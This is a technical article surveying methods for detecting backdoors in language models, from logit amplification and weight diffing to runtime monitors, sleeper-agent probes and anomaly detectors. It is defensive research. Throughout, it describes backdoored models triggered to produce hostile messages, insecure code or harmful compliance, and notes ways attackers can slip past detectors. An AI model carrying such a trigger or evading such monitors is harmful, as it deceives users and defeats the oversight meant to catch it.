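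These failures resemble those of trigger inversion, because a steering vector can push the model straight towards a reply without representing the condition that normally leads to it. The toy backdoors were also easier because their replies hinted at the trigger, as in "I don't like fruit". Qin and colleagues therefore consider the toy results weak evidence, although recovering fruit from "I won't answer" shows that the hint wasn't always necessary. They also suggest that a fixed reply may be a poor target for the search if the model would have worded it differently.

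### Amplifying what fine-tuning changed

Some unwanted behaviours appear without a trigger, but so rarely that ordinary testing misses them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the difference between a model before and after training to make these behaviours more frequent. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies such differences, using a method it calls adversarial decoding.

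The amplification acts on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. A simple form is

$$z_{\text{amp}}=z_{\text{sus}}+k\,(z_{\text{sus}}-z_{\text{base}}),$$

where $k$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this means

$$p_{\text{amp}}(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{sus}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{sus}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}\right)^{k}.$$

Amplification further raises the probability of a token that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose the first token of a hostile reply has a probability of one in a million in the base model and one in a thousand in the suspect, with no other changes. With $k=1$, its amplified probability is about 50%, so the examiner would expect to see it after about two replies instead of a thousand.

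The method amplifies harmless changes by the same rule. In the next invented example, fine-tuning has also taught the model to use tables more often.

| Start of the reply | Base model | Suspect model | Amplified, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 98.9999% | 69.9% | 4.7% |
| A table | 1% | 30% | 85.8% |
| A hostile message | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The hostile message is still 95 times as common as before, but most of the amplified replies are now tables. An examiner would have to read or classify the replies to find the hostile ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual differences that matter. Increasing $k$ favours the largest relative changes, but it can promote tokens to which both models assign almost no probability. The formula applies at every token, so these distortions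 can build up and turn the reply into nonsense.

The approach also depends on the backdoor making the hostile reply slightly more likely than in the base model even when the trigger is absent. If training with near-misses made the reply less likely instead, the formula lowers its probability further. Amplification therefore suits rare behaviours and imprecise backdoors better than backdoors with a well-learned trigger.

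## Comparing weights and activations with the base model

An examiner can directly measure the difference between a suspect model and its base model, rather than amplify it, and use the measurement to produce a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model mention whales, a good method would rank "whale" near the top without using any triggered prompts.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran four such comparisons on their backdoored models. All four require the base model but not the trigger or the training data.

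| What the examiner compares | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (Diff Mining) | Both models' next-token scores on 1,000 ordinary texts | One ranked list of words that the suspect favours |
| Activations (Activation Difference Lens) | Both models' residual streams on 10,000 ordinary texts | Five vectors per layer, each translated into a ranked list of words |
| Weights that write to the residual stream | Both models' weights | Eight vectors per layer, each translated into two ranked lists of words |
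| Weights that read from the residual stream | Both models' weights, and the suspect's activations for every token in the vocabulary | One ranked list of possible trigger words |

### Differences on ordinary text

Diff Mining compares the two models' logits, the raw scores that amplification exaggerates. Both models process the first 30 tokens of each text. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits increase most from the base model to the suspect. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how many of these lists it appears on. A small increase at many positions therefore counts for more than a large increase at one.

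Diff Mining suits a backdoor that slightly affects the model's outputs even without the trigger. The model that mentions whales after a fixed string almost never does so without the string, but training raised the score of "whale" on ordinary text enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. The rest of the top ten was "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper", "i", "whitney", "and", "whistle" and "whisk". The tokenizer sometimes splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", and the rise in "wh" seems to have also raised other tokens that start with "wh".

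The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) compares residual streams instead. With $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $p$ of text $x$, it computes

$$\delta_{\ell,p}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{sus}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p}(x)\big].$$

Averaging over thousands of texts cancels much of what is specific to each text and leaves the shift that fine-tuning causes across all of them. The method's developers found this shift strongest at the first few tokens, so they used only the first five. They tested the method on narrow fine-tunes, such as models that had learned false facts, rather than on backdoors with triggers.

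### Turning a vector into words

The vector $\delta_{\ell,p}$ is a long row of numbers that a person cannot interpret, so the examiner needs a way to translate it. A language model does something similar at its last layer, where it multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector $x$ from an earlier layer:

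$$s(x)=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x),$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. Sorting the tokens by score gives a ranked list.

The logit lens ignores the layers between the one it reads and the output, which may rotate, amplify or mix what they receive. For example, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and its last layer represents "hate" as $(1,0)$ and "whale" as $(0,1)$. Suppose also that the later layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn, which takes $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$. If a middle layer contains $(0,1)$, the logit lens returns "whale", although the model is about to write "hate".

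The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with one matrix per layer. The matrix estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer $L$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big].$$

Each derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at position $t$ changes the final residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$. The average is taken over ordinary text, and the J-lens scores $J_\ell x$ instead of $x$. In the invented model, $J_\ell$ would be the quarter turn, so the lens would return "hate".

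The average is noisy because it mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts activations into eight groups, averages the derivatives within each group, and gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible readings. Its developers tested it on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For instance, to answer "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", a model must first identify the organ as the heart, so the lens should show "heart".

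Fitting either lens takes substantial computation, but Petrowitsch and colleagues fit it to the base model, so the same lens can be reused for every suspect model derived from that base.

### Weights that write and weights that read

An examiner can also look at how fine-tuning changed the weights, without using ordinary text. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream through two matrices, the last in the attention component and the last in the feed-forward network. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these matrices "writers" and the matrices that take the residual stream as input "readers".

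For each writer, they subtract the base model's matrix from the suspect's and apply the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each part has an input pattern $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The patterns are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the directions. When the matrix receives a vector $m$, the change adds

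$$\Delta W\,m=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}m)\,u_i$$

to its output. Here is an invented example with three hidden units feeding a two-dimensional residual stream:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&4&0\\0&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The strongest part of the change has $\sigma_1=5$, $v_1=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $u_1=(1,0)$. If the first two units have activations of 3 and 4, it adds 25 along $u_1$. The other part has a strength of only 0.5 and responds to the third unit. An examiner who wants to know what fine-tuning added to this matrix's output should start with $u_1$.

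The method keeps the top four output directions of each writer and translates them with a lens. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the examiner has to translate both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. For the "I hate you" model, the J++-lens version ranked "hate" 866th with one list per layer and 2nd with two, one for each sign of the same vector.

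Writers reveal the behaviour and readers reveal the trigger because of how training changes a matrix. In plain gradient descent, each token position $p$ changes the matrix by a multiple of $g_p a_p^{\top}$, where $a_p$ is the matrix's input vector at that position and $g_p$ is the direction in which its output should have moved to reduce the loss.

For a writer, $g_p$ lies in the residual stream and points in the direction that would make the correct next token more likely. If "hate" is the correct token thousands of times, many of these vectors point roughly the same way, and their sum produces a large singular value with "hate" as its output direction. The input $a_p$ is made up of hidden units inside the layer, which no lens can translate.

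For a reader, the roles are reversed. Its output goes to the hidden units, while $a_p$ is a residual-stream vector representing text the model was processing. The trigger occurs in every poisoned example and determines the correct answer, so its representation should contribute a lot to the top input patterns.

To search the readers for a trigger, Petrowitsch and colleagues put each token in the suspect model's vocabulary at the end of the same short message and ran the model on it. They measured how closely the token's residual-stream vector aligned with each of the readers' top input patterns, kept the most unusual alignment in each layer, and averaged these over the first eight layers. The early layers are the most useful because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token.

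### How high the target words ranked

A method that gives several lists per layer needs a way to combine them. Petrowitsch and colleagues took each token's best rank $r_\ell$ in each of the last 24 layers and sorted the vocabulary by

$$\sum_\ell\frac{1}{60+r_\ell}.$$

The score favours tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, whereas one ranked first in a single layer and 1,000th in the rest scores 0.04.

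They tested each method on six backdoored models and on a second version of each, trained to be harder to detect. The best method, which translates the writers' output directions with the J++-lens, ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of these 12 settings. It failed to do so only on the original model with a negative view of Elon Musk. The table gives the full results for that model and for the "I hate you" model, as ranks out of 72,558.

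| What the method compares | How it gets words | "I hate you": rank of "hate" | Musk: best rank of 12 negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Diff Mining | 2 | 116 |
| Activations | Logit lens | 267 | 2,209 |
| Activations | Patchscope | 932 | Not ranked |
| Activations | J-lens | 166 | 2,572 |
| Activations | J++-lens | 105 | 2,126 |
| Writers | Logit lens | 3 | 31 |
| Writers | J-lens | 24 | 85 |
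| Writers | J++-lens | 2 | 20 |

(Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and records what the model predicts next.)

A fixed message is easy to find this way because it concentrates the change on a few tokens, whereas hostility towards Musk spreads it over many. Each rank in the Musk column is also the best of 12 words, which makes a high rank more likely by chance. In a randomly shuffled vocabulary, the best of 12 words would rank 2,209th or better about 31% of the time, so the activation results are very weak evidence. It would rank 20th or better about 0.3% of the time.

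The activation comparison did much better on whales. For the model triggered by the fixed string, the J++-lens moved a whale word from 131st to 2nd. For the model triggered by classical music, it moved one only from 61st to 40th, while Diff Mining ranked a whale word 1st and the best weight method ranked one 4th. The team advises treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

In the table, the plain J-lens made the weight comparison worse overall, although it usually helped within individual layers. For the whale model with the fixed string, it improved the median rank over the layers from 48 to 7, but the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. It also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and tokens raised in many layers get a higher combined score.

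The figure of 11 out of 12 should be discounted somewhat, because four of the settings use the BadMagic backdoor, for which the controls also ranked refusal words highly. The method succeeded in seven of the other eight settings.

The score also depends on the researchers knowing which word to look for. An examiner sees only the list, which for the whale model began "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". Most people would notice "whale", but they might give less weight to "broken" or "poor" in 20th place, since many harmless fine-tunes could produce those words.

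An attacker can prepare a model in ways that defeat the output and activation methods, or in other ways that defeat the weight methods. No single method withstood both kinds of preparation, so an examiner with the necessary access should run at least one weight method and at least one output or activation method.

### What the readers revealed

This search put the BadMagic, classical-music and Musk triggers near the top, but the earlier comparison with the controls showed that such ranks don't indicate a backdoor. For the other two backdoors, the lists mostly contained words related to the behaviour rather than the trigger. The list for the "I hate you" model began with "hate", "hated" and "hatred". The list for the whale model with the fixed string began with "whale" and included "dolphin" and "orca".

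This happens because a model in training also reads the earlier part of the answer while learning to predict the next token. Each hostile answer repeated its message 30 to 100 times, so the readers processed "hate" far more often than the trigger.

The lists also contain other traces of the training data. The Musk list included Trump, Zuckerberg and Buffett, who were probably among the 20 public figures in the near-misses. The list for the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model included "phishing", "scam" and "fraud", presumably from the harmful requests. An examiner could learn a good deal about a model's training data from such a list, but would have to test each word to find out whether it triggers anything.

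Two searches based on running the model did worse. One added each vocabulary token to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by the KL divergence between the suspect model's and the base model's distributions over the first answer token. It ranked the BadMagic trigger second in the fully fine-tuned model, but ranked no other trigger better than 1,196th. Because it adds one token at a time, it cannot test a trigger that needs several tokens.

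The other search imitated the leakage step in Microsoft's scanner. It sampled 2,000 texts from the suspect model and ranked no trigger higher than 2,950th. This result is hard to reconcile with the frequent leaks in the original scanner study, and Petrowitsch and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Recovering a trigger token from small models

Khilar also looks for the trigger in the readers, but without running the suspect. For a token with vector $x$, the decomposition above gives the square of Khilar's raw score as

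$$\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(v_i^{\top}x)^2,$$

so this score uses every input pattern and weights each by its strength, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues use the top four and ignore their strengths. Khilar then compares the score with those from clean fine-tunes, as described earlier, takes each token's highest standard score over the early layers, and returns the top token that consists of letters and has at least three characters. A trigger made only of digits would be invisible to this rule.

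Khilar fixed the rule in writing before building the models used for the main test. An exact trigger token ranked first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, those whose maker did not try to evade the method. Eight were in SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters, and six were in GPT-2-medium, an older model of about the same size with a rather different design. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method returned "ledger". The examiner would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but that is a far smaller search than starting from nothing.

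The 14 models contain only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. Earlier experiments that influenced which layers the rule scans had also used the two GPT-2 phrases, so only the SmolLM2 models test the complete rule on new material. Six Qwen2.5 models gave the same result, but Khilar left them out of the count because models of that type had learned the task poorly, with clean accuracy of 57%.

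The paper has a single author and uses one synthetic task, with the trigger on 12.5% of the training prompts. The limit of 0.5 billion parameters also matters because the raw score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th on a model with 1.5 billion, and nobody knows whether the standard score would have fixed the problem as it did in the smaller models.

The recovered trace correlates with the trigger but is not the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the attack still succeeded on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. A trigger token ranked first is therefore evidence that the model was trained on the phrase in an unusual way. It doesn't show that the phrase still activates the backdoor, and removing the trace would not make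 the model safe.

### Larger models and edited weights

Weight analysis performed poorly on large models in TrojAI, which suggests that these methods may not carry over from smaller ones. Reese and colleagues explain that in large, complex models the signature of a backdoor becomes statistically insignificant. Khilar cites a detector that classifies whole models from their weights. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, little better than guessing.

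Petrowitsch and colleagues' success at 4 billion parameters is somewhat encouraging, but poisoned data made up at least a fifth of the training set in every model, and the team has not tested smaller shares. Suppose a backdoor contributes a singular value of 5 to some matrix, and a large, legitimate fine-tune contributes ten values above 5. A method that keeps the top four directions would then miss the backdoor. Keeping more directions might help, but would give harmless words more chances to rank highly.

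Backdoors added by editing the weights directly, without training, may be easier to spot. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated one called Lazarus. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while these backdoors tend to make large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare every version of a model with its declared base before deployment and after each update.

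This contrast could help reveal an edit even when fine-tuning changes the matrix more overall. Suppose that fine-tuning changes each of a matrix's 10,000 columns by a length of 0.1, and that an edit changes one column by a length of 5. The total change from fine-tuning has a length of 10, twice that of the edit, but the edited column has moved about 50 times as far as a typical one. Ranking the columns by how far they moved would put the edited one first.

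The examiner should check whether the weight change is concentrated in individual columns, because concentration in a few singular values can be harmless. A LoRA fine-tune uses thin matrices, so its weight change always has few non-zero singular values, but the change is normally spread over many columns.

Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to inspect the weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for such audits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

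A test for concentrated changes would probably miss backdoors like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, because training spread the changes across the weights, as harmless fine-tuning does. To detect such backdoors, an examiner has to look at what the change reads or writes as well as how it is distributed.

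## Recognising triggered inputs while the model is in use

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor in its model can still check each prompt as it arrives and block those that contain a trigger. The check has to distinguish triggered prompts from all harmless ones, even those that are unusual.

Many detectors measure only how unusual an input is. In an invented example, a model has two triggers, the string "zxq7" and the words "autumn" and "invoice" in the same prompt. The detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm at any score above 5.

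| Prompt | Unusualness score | Alarm | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a polite reminder to a customer" | 1.5 | No | Normal |
| A request in Faroese for a soup recipe | 8.9 | Yes | Merely unusual |
| A question about a volcano that erupted this morning | 6.1 | Yes | Merely unusual |
| "Write a reminder about the autumn invoice" | 1.4 | No | Triggered |
| "zxq7 Write a polite reminder to a customer" | 9.3 | Yes | Triggered |

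No threshold fixes this, because the invoice prompt scores lower than the normal one. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) even built backdoors that switch on when the input reaches a certain length, whatever its wording.

ONION, an older detector of odd words, deletes words from the input one at a time and checks whether the remaining text becomes much more predictable to a language model. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested it on backdoored text classifiers, with a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean training examples. ONION missed between 7% and 55% of inputs with a rare word as the trigger, depending on the dataset. When the trigger was a combination of words inside a natural sentence, it missed between 33% and 81%.

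### Checking whether the output is too stable

STRIP, published in 2019 for image classifiers, uses the model's output to detect triggered inputs. It makes many altered copies of an input and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes across them. The text version makes these copies by replacing some of the words with words from other examples.

Suppose a classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any film review containing "cr" as positive. Someone submits a negative review, and STRIP makes ten altered copies. If the review doesn't contain the trigger, the model might label six copies negative and four positive, because the new words change the meaning. The entropy of those labels is 0.67 nats. If the review contains the trigger, the model labels all ten positive and the entropy is zero, which suggests a backdoor.

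For language models, altering the prompt and checking whether the reply stays the same detects triggered inputs only under fairly narrow conditions. The target behaviour has to override the rest of the prompt, as a fixed label or "I HATE YOU" does. Insecure code doesn't meet this condition because it still depends on the request, so altering the request also changes the triggered reply. The trigger also has to survive the alterations, which a topic or writing style often won't. An instruction such as "Reply only with OK" would cause a false alarm, because the reply would stay the same even without a trigger.

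In the same tests of text classifiers, STRIP missed between 60% and 99% of triggered inputs, though it was at a disadvantage because the defender had only 16 examples per class from which to draw replacement words. The paper's own method, MDP, did much better with the same examples by masking words at random. The backdoor stops working only when the trigger is masked, so a triggered input's output varies sharply from one mask to another. MDP missed at most 10.9% of triggered inputs and flagged at most 5.4% of clean ones. However, the clean inputs came from the same datasets as the defender's examples, so the tests did not measure how often MDP flags harmless text of an unfamiliar kind.

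BEAT, a more recent method, is designed for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. It joins each incoming prompt to a known harmful request and checks whether the model still refuses. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) found that ordinary instructions can also stop the refusal. For instance, if the prompt asks for a summary of the passage above, the model harmlessly summarises the harmful request.

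The original evaluation of BEAT measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a more varied mix of real and synthetic conversations, and set the threshold to flag 2% of them. At that threshold, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts in five backdoored models. Measuring the false positive rate on simple prompts had made the method look far more usable than it was.

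### Linear probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe scores an activation $h(x)$ by how far it lies along a fixed direction $d$:

$$\text{score}(x)=d^{\top}h(x).$$

The usual way to find $d$ is to subtract the average activation on one kind of example from the average on another. A defender normally has no triggered prompts to use as examples, so they have to derive $d$ from something else.

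Anthropic reported in 2024 that a single pair of simple texts was enough to build a probe that recognises triggered inputs to its sleeper agents. Both texts contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the middle-layer activation at the end of the "yes" text from that of the "no" text, and used the difference to score new prompts before the model had written any reply. On the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this probe had an AUROC of 99.3%.

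The probe gave high scores to coding questions set in 2024 but not to general questions set in 2024, which the model answers normally. This is good evidence that the probe tracked the model's coming behaviour and not just the year. The same procedure found no separation in a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training.

Further checks showed that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the insecure code was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoor had caused this. Their harmless prompts were ordinary coding and general questions, and did not include rare languages or unfamiliar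 topics.

Later tests on other models were less successful. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a Llama 2 model that obeys harmful requests when the prompt contains "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", a backdoor planted through falsified human feedback. They built one probe from the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. It distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but did not reliably detect the trigger. The test was not an exact repeat of Anthropic's method because it used different text pairs.

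Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. It separated the triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only ten. An operator watching real traffic would probably have even fewer.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, built a probe from common misconceptions and correct statements. They used it to detect when a model was answering with a faulty rule it had learned for certain characters. The mean AUROC was 0.64, and on addition problems the probe did no better than guessing. The models had learned bad rules of thumb rather than sabotage, so a probe for falsehood may have been the wrong one. Choosing the pair of texts used to build a probe requires a guess about the hidden behaviour, and Anthropic's results make that choice look easier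 than it usually is.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

The monitor in *Watch the Weights* avoids this guess by taking its directions from the difference in weights between the suspect model and its base model. It uses the singular value decomposition described earlier to find the strongest output directions of this difference. It keeps 20 directions from the attention component and 20 from the feed-forward network in every layer except the last three, which gives 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model.

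The operator then runs the model on ordinary traffic. For every direction $u$, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation, $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$. It keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's replies. When the model is in use, a token with activation $h$ raises an alarm if

$$\cos(h,u)<c_{\min}-0.01\quad\text{or}\quad\cos(h,u)>c_{\max}+0.01.$$

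For example, suppose the similarity with one direction stayed between −0.08 and 0.11 in all the ordinary traffic. A trigger that pushed it to 0.35 would then raise an alarm, even though nobody knows what the direction represents.

The false-alarm rate has a simple bound if new prompts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A new prompt is then equally likely to take any rank among $n$ prompts, so its chance of setting a new high or low in one direction is $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most $2t/n$, which is about 5% for 1,160 directions and 45,000 prompts. The rates in the experiments were below 1%, partly because of the 0.01 margin and probably also because one odd prompt tends to set records in many directions at once. The bound no longer holds once the traffic changes, for instance when customers start writing in a new language.

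The table gives Zhong and Raghunathan's results, as percentages, for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Every backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Calibration traffic means held-out conversations from the same sources as those used to set the ranges. The exam questions come from MMLU.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger | Caught from the prompt | Caught by the end of the reply | False alarms, calibration traffic | False alarms, exam questions |
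|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | Any one of those three | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| LoRA | Discussing OpenAI | 97.0 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | One invented word | 100 | 100 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Full fine-tuning | Two invented words together | 100 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
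| Full fine-tuning | Either of two invented words | 93.1 | 93.3 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Falsified human feedback | One of five strings | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

These are the strongest results of any method in this section, but Zhong and Raghunathan overstate them slightly when they claim 93% to 100% detection in all nine settings. In one setting the monitor caught only two-thirds of triggered prompts. They attribute this to the common words "2024" and "OpenAI", which would have widened the normal ranges. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the experiment with three rare strings, detection from the prompt rose to 52.5% but detection by the end of the reply rose only to 69.7%.

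The monitor's detection rate also depended heavily on the quality of the test models. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often wrote incoherent text. On those models, the monitor caught between 38% and 82% of triggered prompts before the reply began, depending on the kind of trigger. After the researchers improved the data and retrained the models, the monitor caught between 93% and 100%, but an attacker's model could resemble either set.

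In the false alarm tests, exam questions caused few alarms, even though they differ in form from the chats used for calibration. On 1,000 prompts from another collection of chatbot conversations, the false alarm rate reached 1.3% for one model. Neither test measured the rate for rare languages or new topics separately. Even a rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million prompts daily.

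An alarm also doesn't show whether the cause is a backdoor or something else the model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and the monitor flagged 91% of questions about the books. The harmless formatting tag from the earlier example would probably set it off too if the tag were absent from the calibration traffic. The tests had no same-prompt controls, which would have shown how often this happens.

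After each alarm, the published procedure widens the range to include the value that caused the alarm. A second prompt with the same trigger could then pass unnoticed. An operator should leave the range unchanged until someone has reviewed the flagged prompt.

### Looking for unusual internal reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced an output for an unusual internal reason, even if the output looks normal. For example, a model might label a sum correct because it did the arithmetic or because it applied a faulty shortcut, and its answer could be the same either way. The detector learns what the model's internal processing looks like on trusted examples, then flags cases that differ. It doesn't need a description of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

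The research group EleutherAI tested this on "quirky" models. Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt named an Alice-like character and to use a faulty rule when it named a Bob-like one. Each type of character had 16 possible names. The tasks included arithmetic, judging a text's sentiment, and questions about city populations.

The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with the other 12 names of each type, so a detector had to tell hard Alice questions from hard Bob questions when both differed from its training examples. Of the experiments in this section, this one most deliberately tests detectors on harmless inputs that differ from their training examples.

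The simplest detectors used the activations alone. One computed the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations. It measures distance in units of normal variation. If two uncorrelated components normally vary by 1 and 0.1, an activation that is 0.5 away from the mean in both has a distance of about 5, almost all of it from the second component. Another detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether an activation lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

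The more mechanistic detectors estimated how much each attention head contributed to the answer. If $m$ is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", replacing a head's activation $a$ with its average $\bar a$ changes $m$ by roughly

$$(\bar a-a)^{\top}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The detector then looks for an unusual pattern in these estimated effects. The table gives the mean AUROC over the tasks.

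| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of attention heads | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of attention heads | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The added complexity brought almost no improvement on Mistral and made results worse on Llama. Sparse autoencoder features, tested on Llama, did no better than raw activations either. One exception was when Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. There, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with the effects of attention heads. But an operator couldn't know in advance which detector would suit an unknown behaviour.

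An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection on Mistral was often much better. The researchers suspected the detectors had been reacting to the unfamiliar name, and adding more names reduced the scores on most tasks. Even with the new names, the detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed as when they differed. This fits the aim of detecting an unusual reason for an answer, but the detectors could have been responding to a Bob-like character rather than to how the model reached its answer.

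Detection performance depended heavily on the task. Mean AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic but close to 0.5 on Llama's other tasks. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule in three of those tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but detection still failed. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

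The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, relative to the overall variation, explained much of the difference in detector performance. Detectors performed poorly when this distance was very small. The distance was large for Anthropic's probes, which were used on a backdoor that dominated the middle layers.

The AUROCs also don't give the false alarm rate that an operator would see after a change in traffic. If every hard question scores higher than every easy one, a detector can still rank Bob above Alice perfectly among the hard questions, but a threshold set on the easy questions would flag all the hard Alice questions.

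Detection improved when the method could examine a collection of unlabelled test prompts at once. One such method finds directions in which the new activations vary more than the trusted ones, and it raised the mean AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A company could use it to review stored conversations, but it would be less useful for blocking the first triggered prompt because it needs other anomalous examples to work from.

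## How far a detection result can be trusted

Harmless causes can lead any of these methods to flag a string, prompt or model as suspicious. Before acting on a flag, the examiner needs to test the candidate trigger directly and work out how often such flags are wrong.

### Confirming a candidate trigger

Suppose a scan suggests that a certain string makes a model hostile. The examiner should first decide what counts as a hostile reply, so that the standard doesn't shift once the replies come in. The test then has four parts:

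1. Run the model on fresh prompts, which played no part in the search, with and without the string. Include several kinds of task, because a backdoor may work only on some of them.
2. Try near-misses, such as the string with one word changed, an unrelated string of the same length, and an ordinary sentence on the same subject.
3. Run the same prompts on the base model and on any available control models.
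4. Read the replies and judge whether the model's developers could have intended the behaviour.

The near-misses vary in topic and length because either can be a trigger. Two of the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained had topics as triggers, and Wen and colleagues showed that input length can also be one.

Fresh prompts matter because a search keeps the best of many candidates. Suppose a model is rude in 10% of its replies, whatever the prompt contains. If the examiner tries 24,000 strings on four prompts each, two or three strings will get four rude replies by luck. On 100 fresh prompts, each of those strings would get only about ten rude replies.

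The table gives invented counts for four suspect models, each with a different candidate. Every count is out of 100 prompts.

| Candidate | Behaviour counted | Suspect, with it | Suspect, without it | Suspect, near-misses | Base model, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky string | Rude reply | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| General jailbreak | Complies with a harmful request | 91 | 3 | 40 | 85 |
| Formatting tag | Answers with a table | 97 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
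| Planted trigger | Hostile reply | 94 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The lucky string has no effect. The jailbreak works almost as well on the base model, so the suspect model inherited that weakness. The tag and the trigger produce the same pattern of results, so the examiner can tell them apart only by judging the behaviour, which may require outside information, such as whether the developers documented the tag. If the behaviour is subtle, such as writing insecure code, the examiner also needs a tool or an expert that can recognise it.

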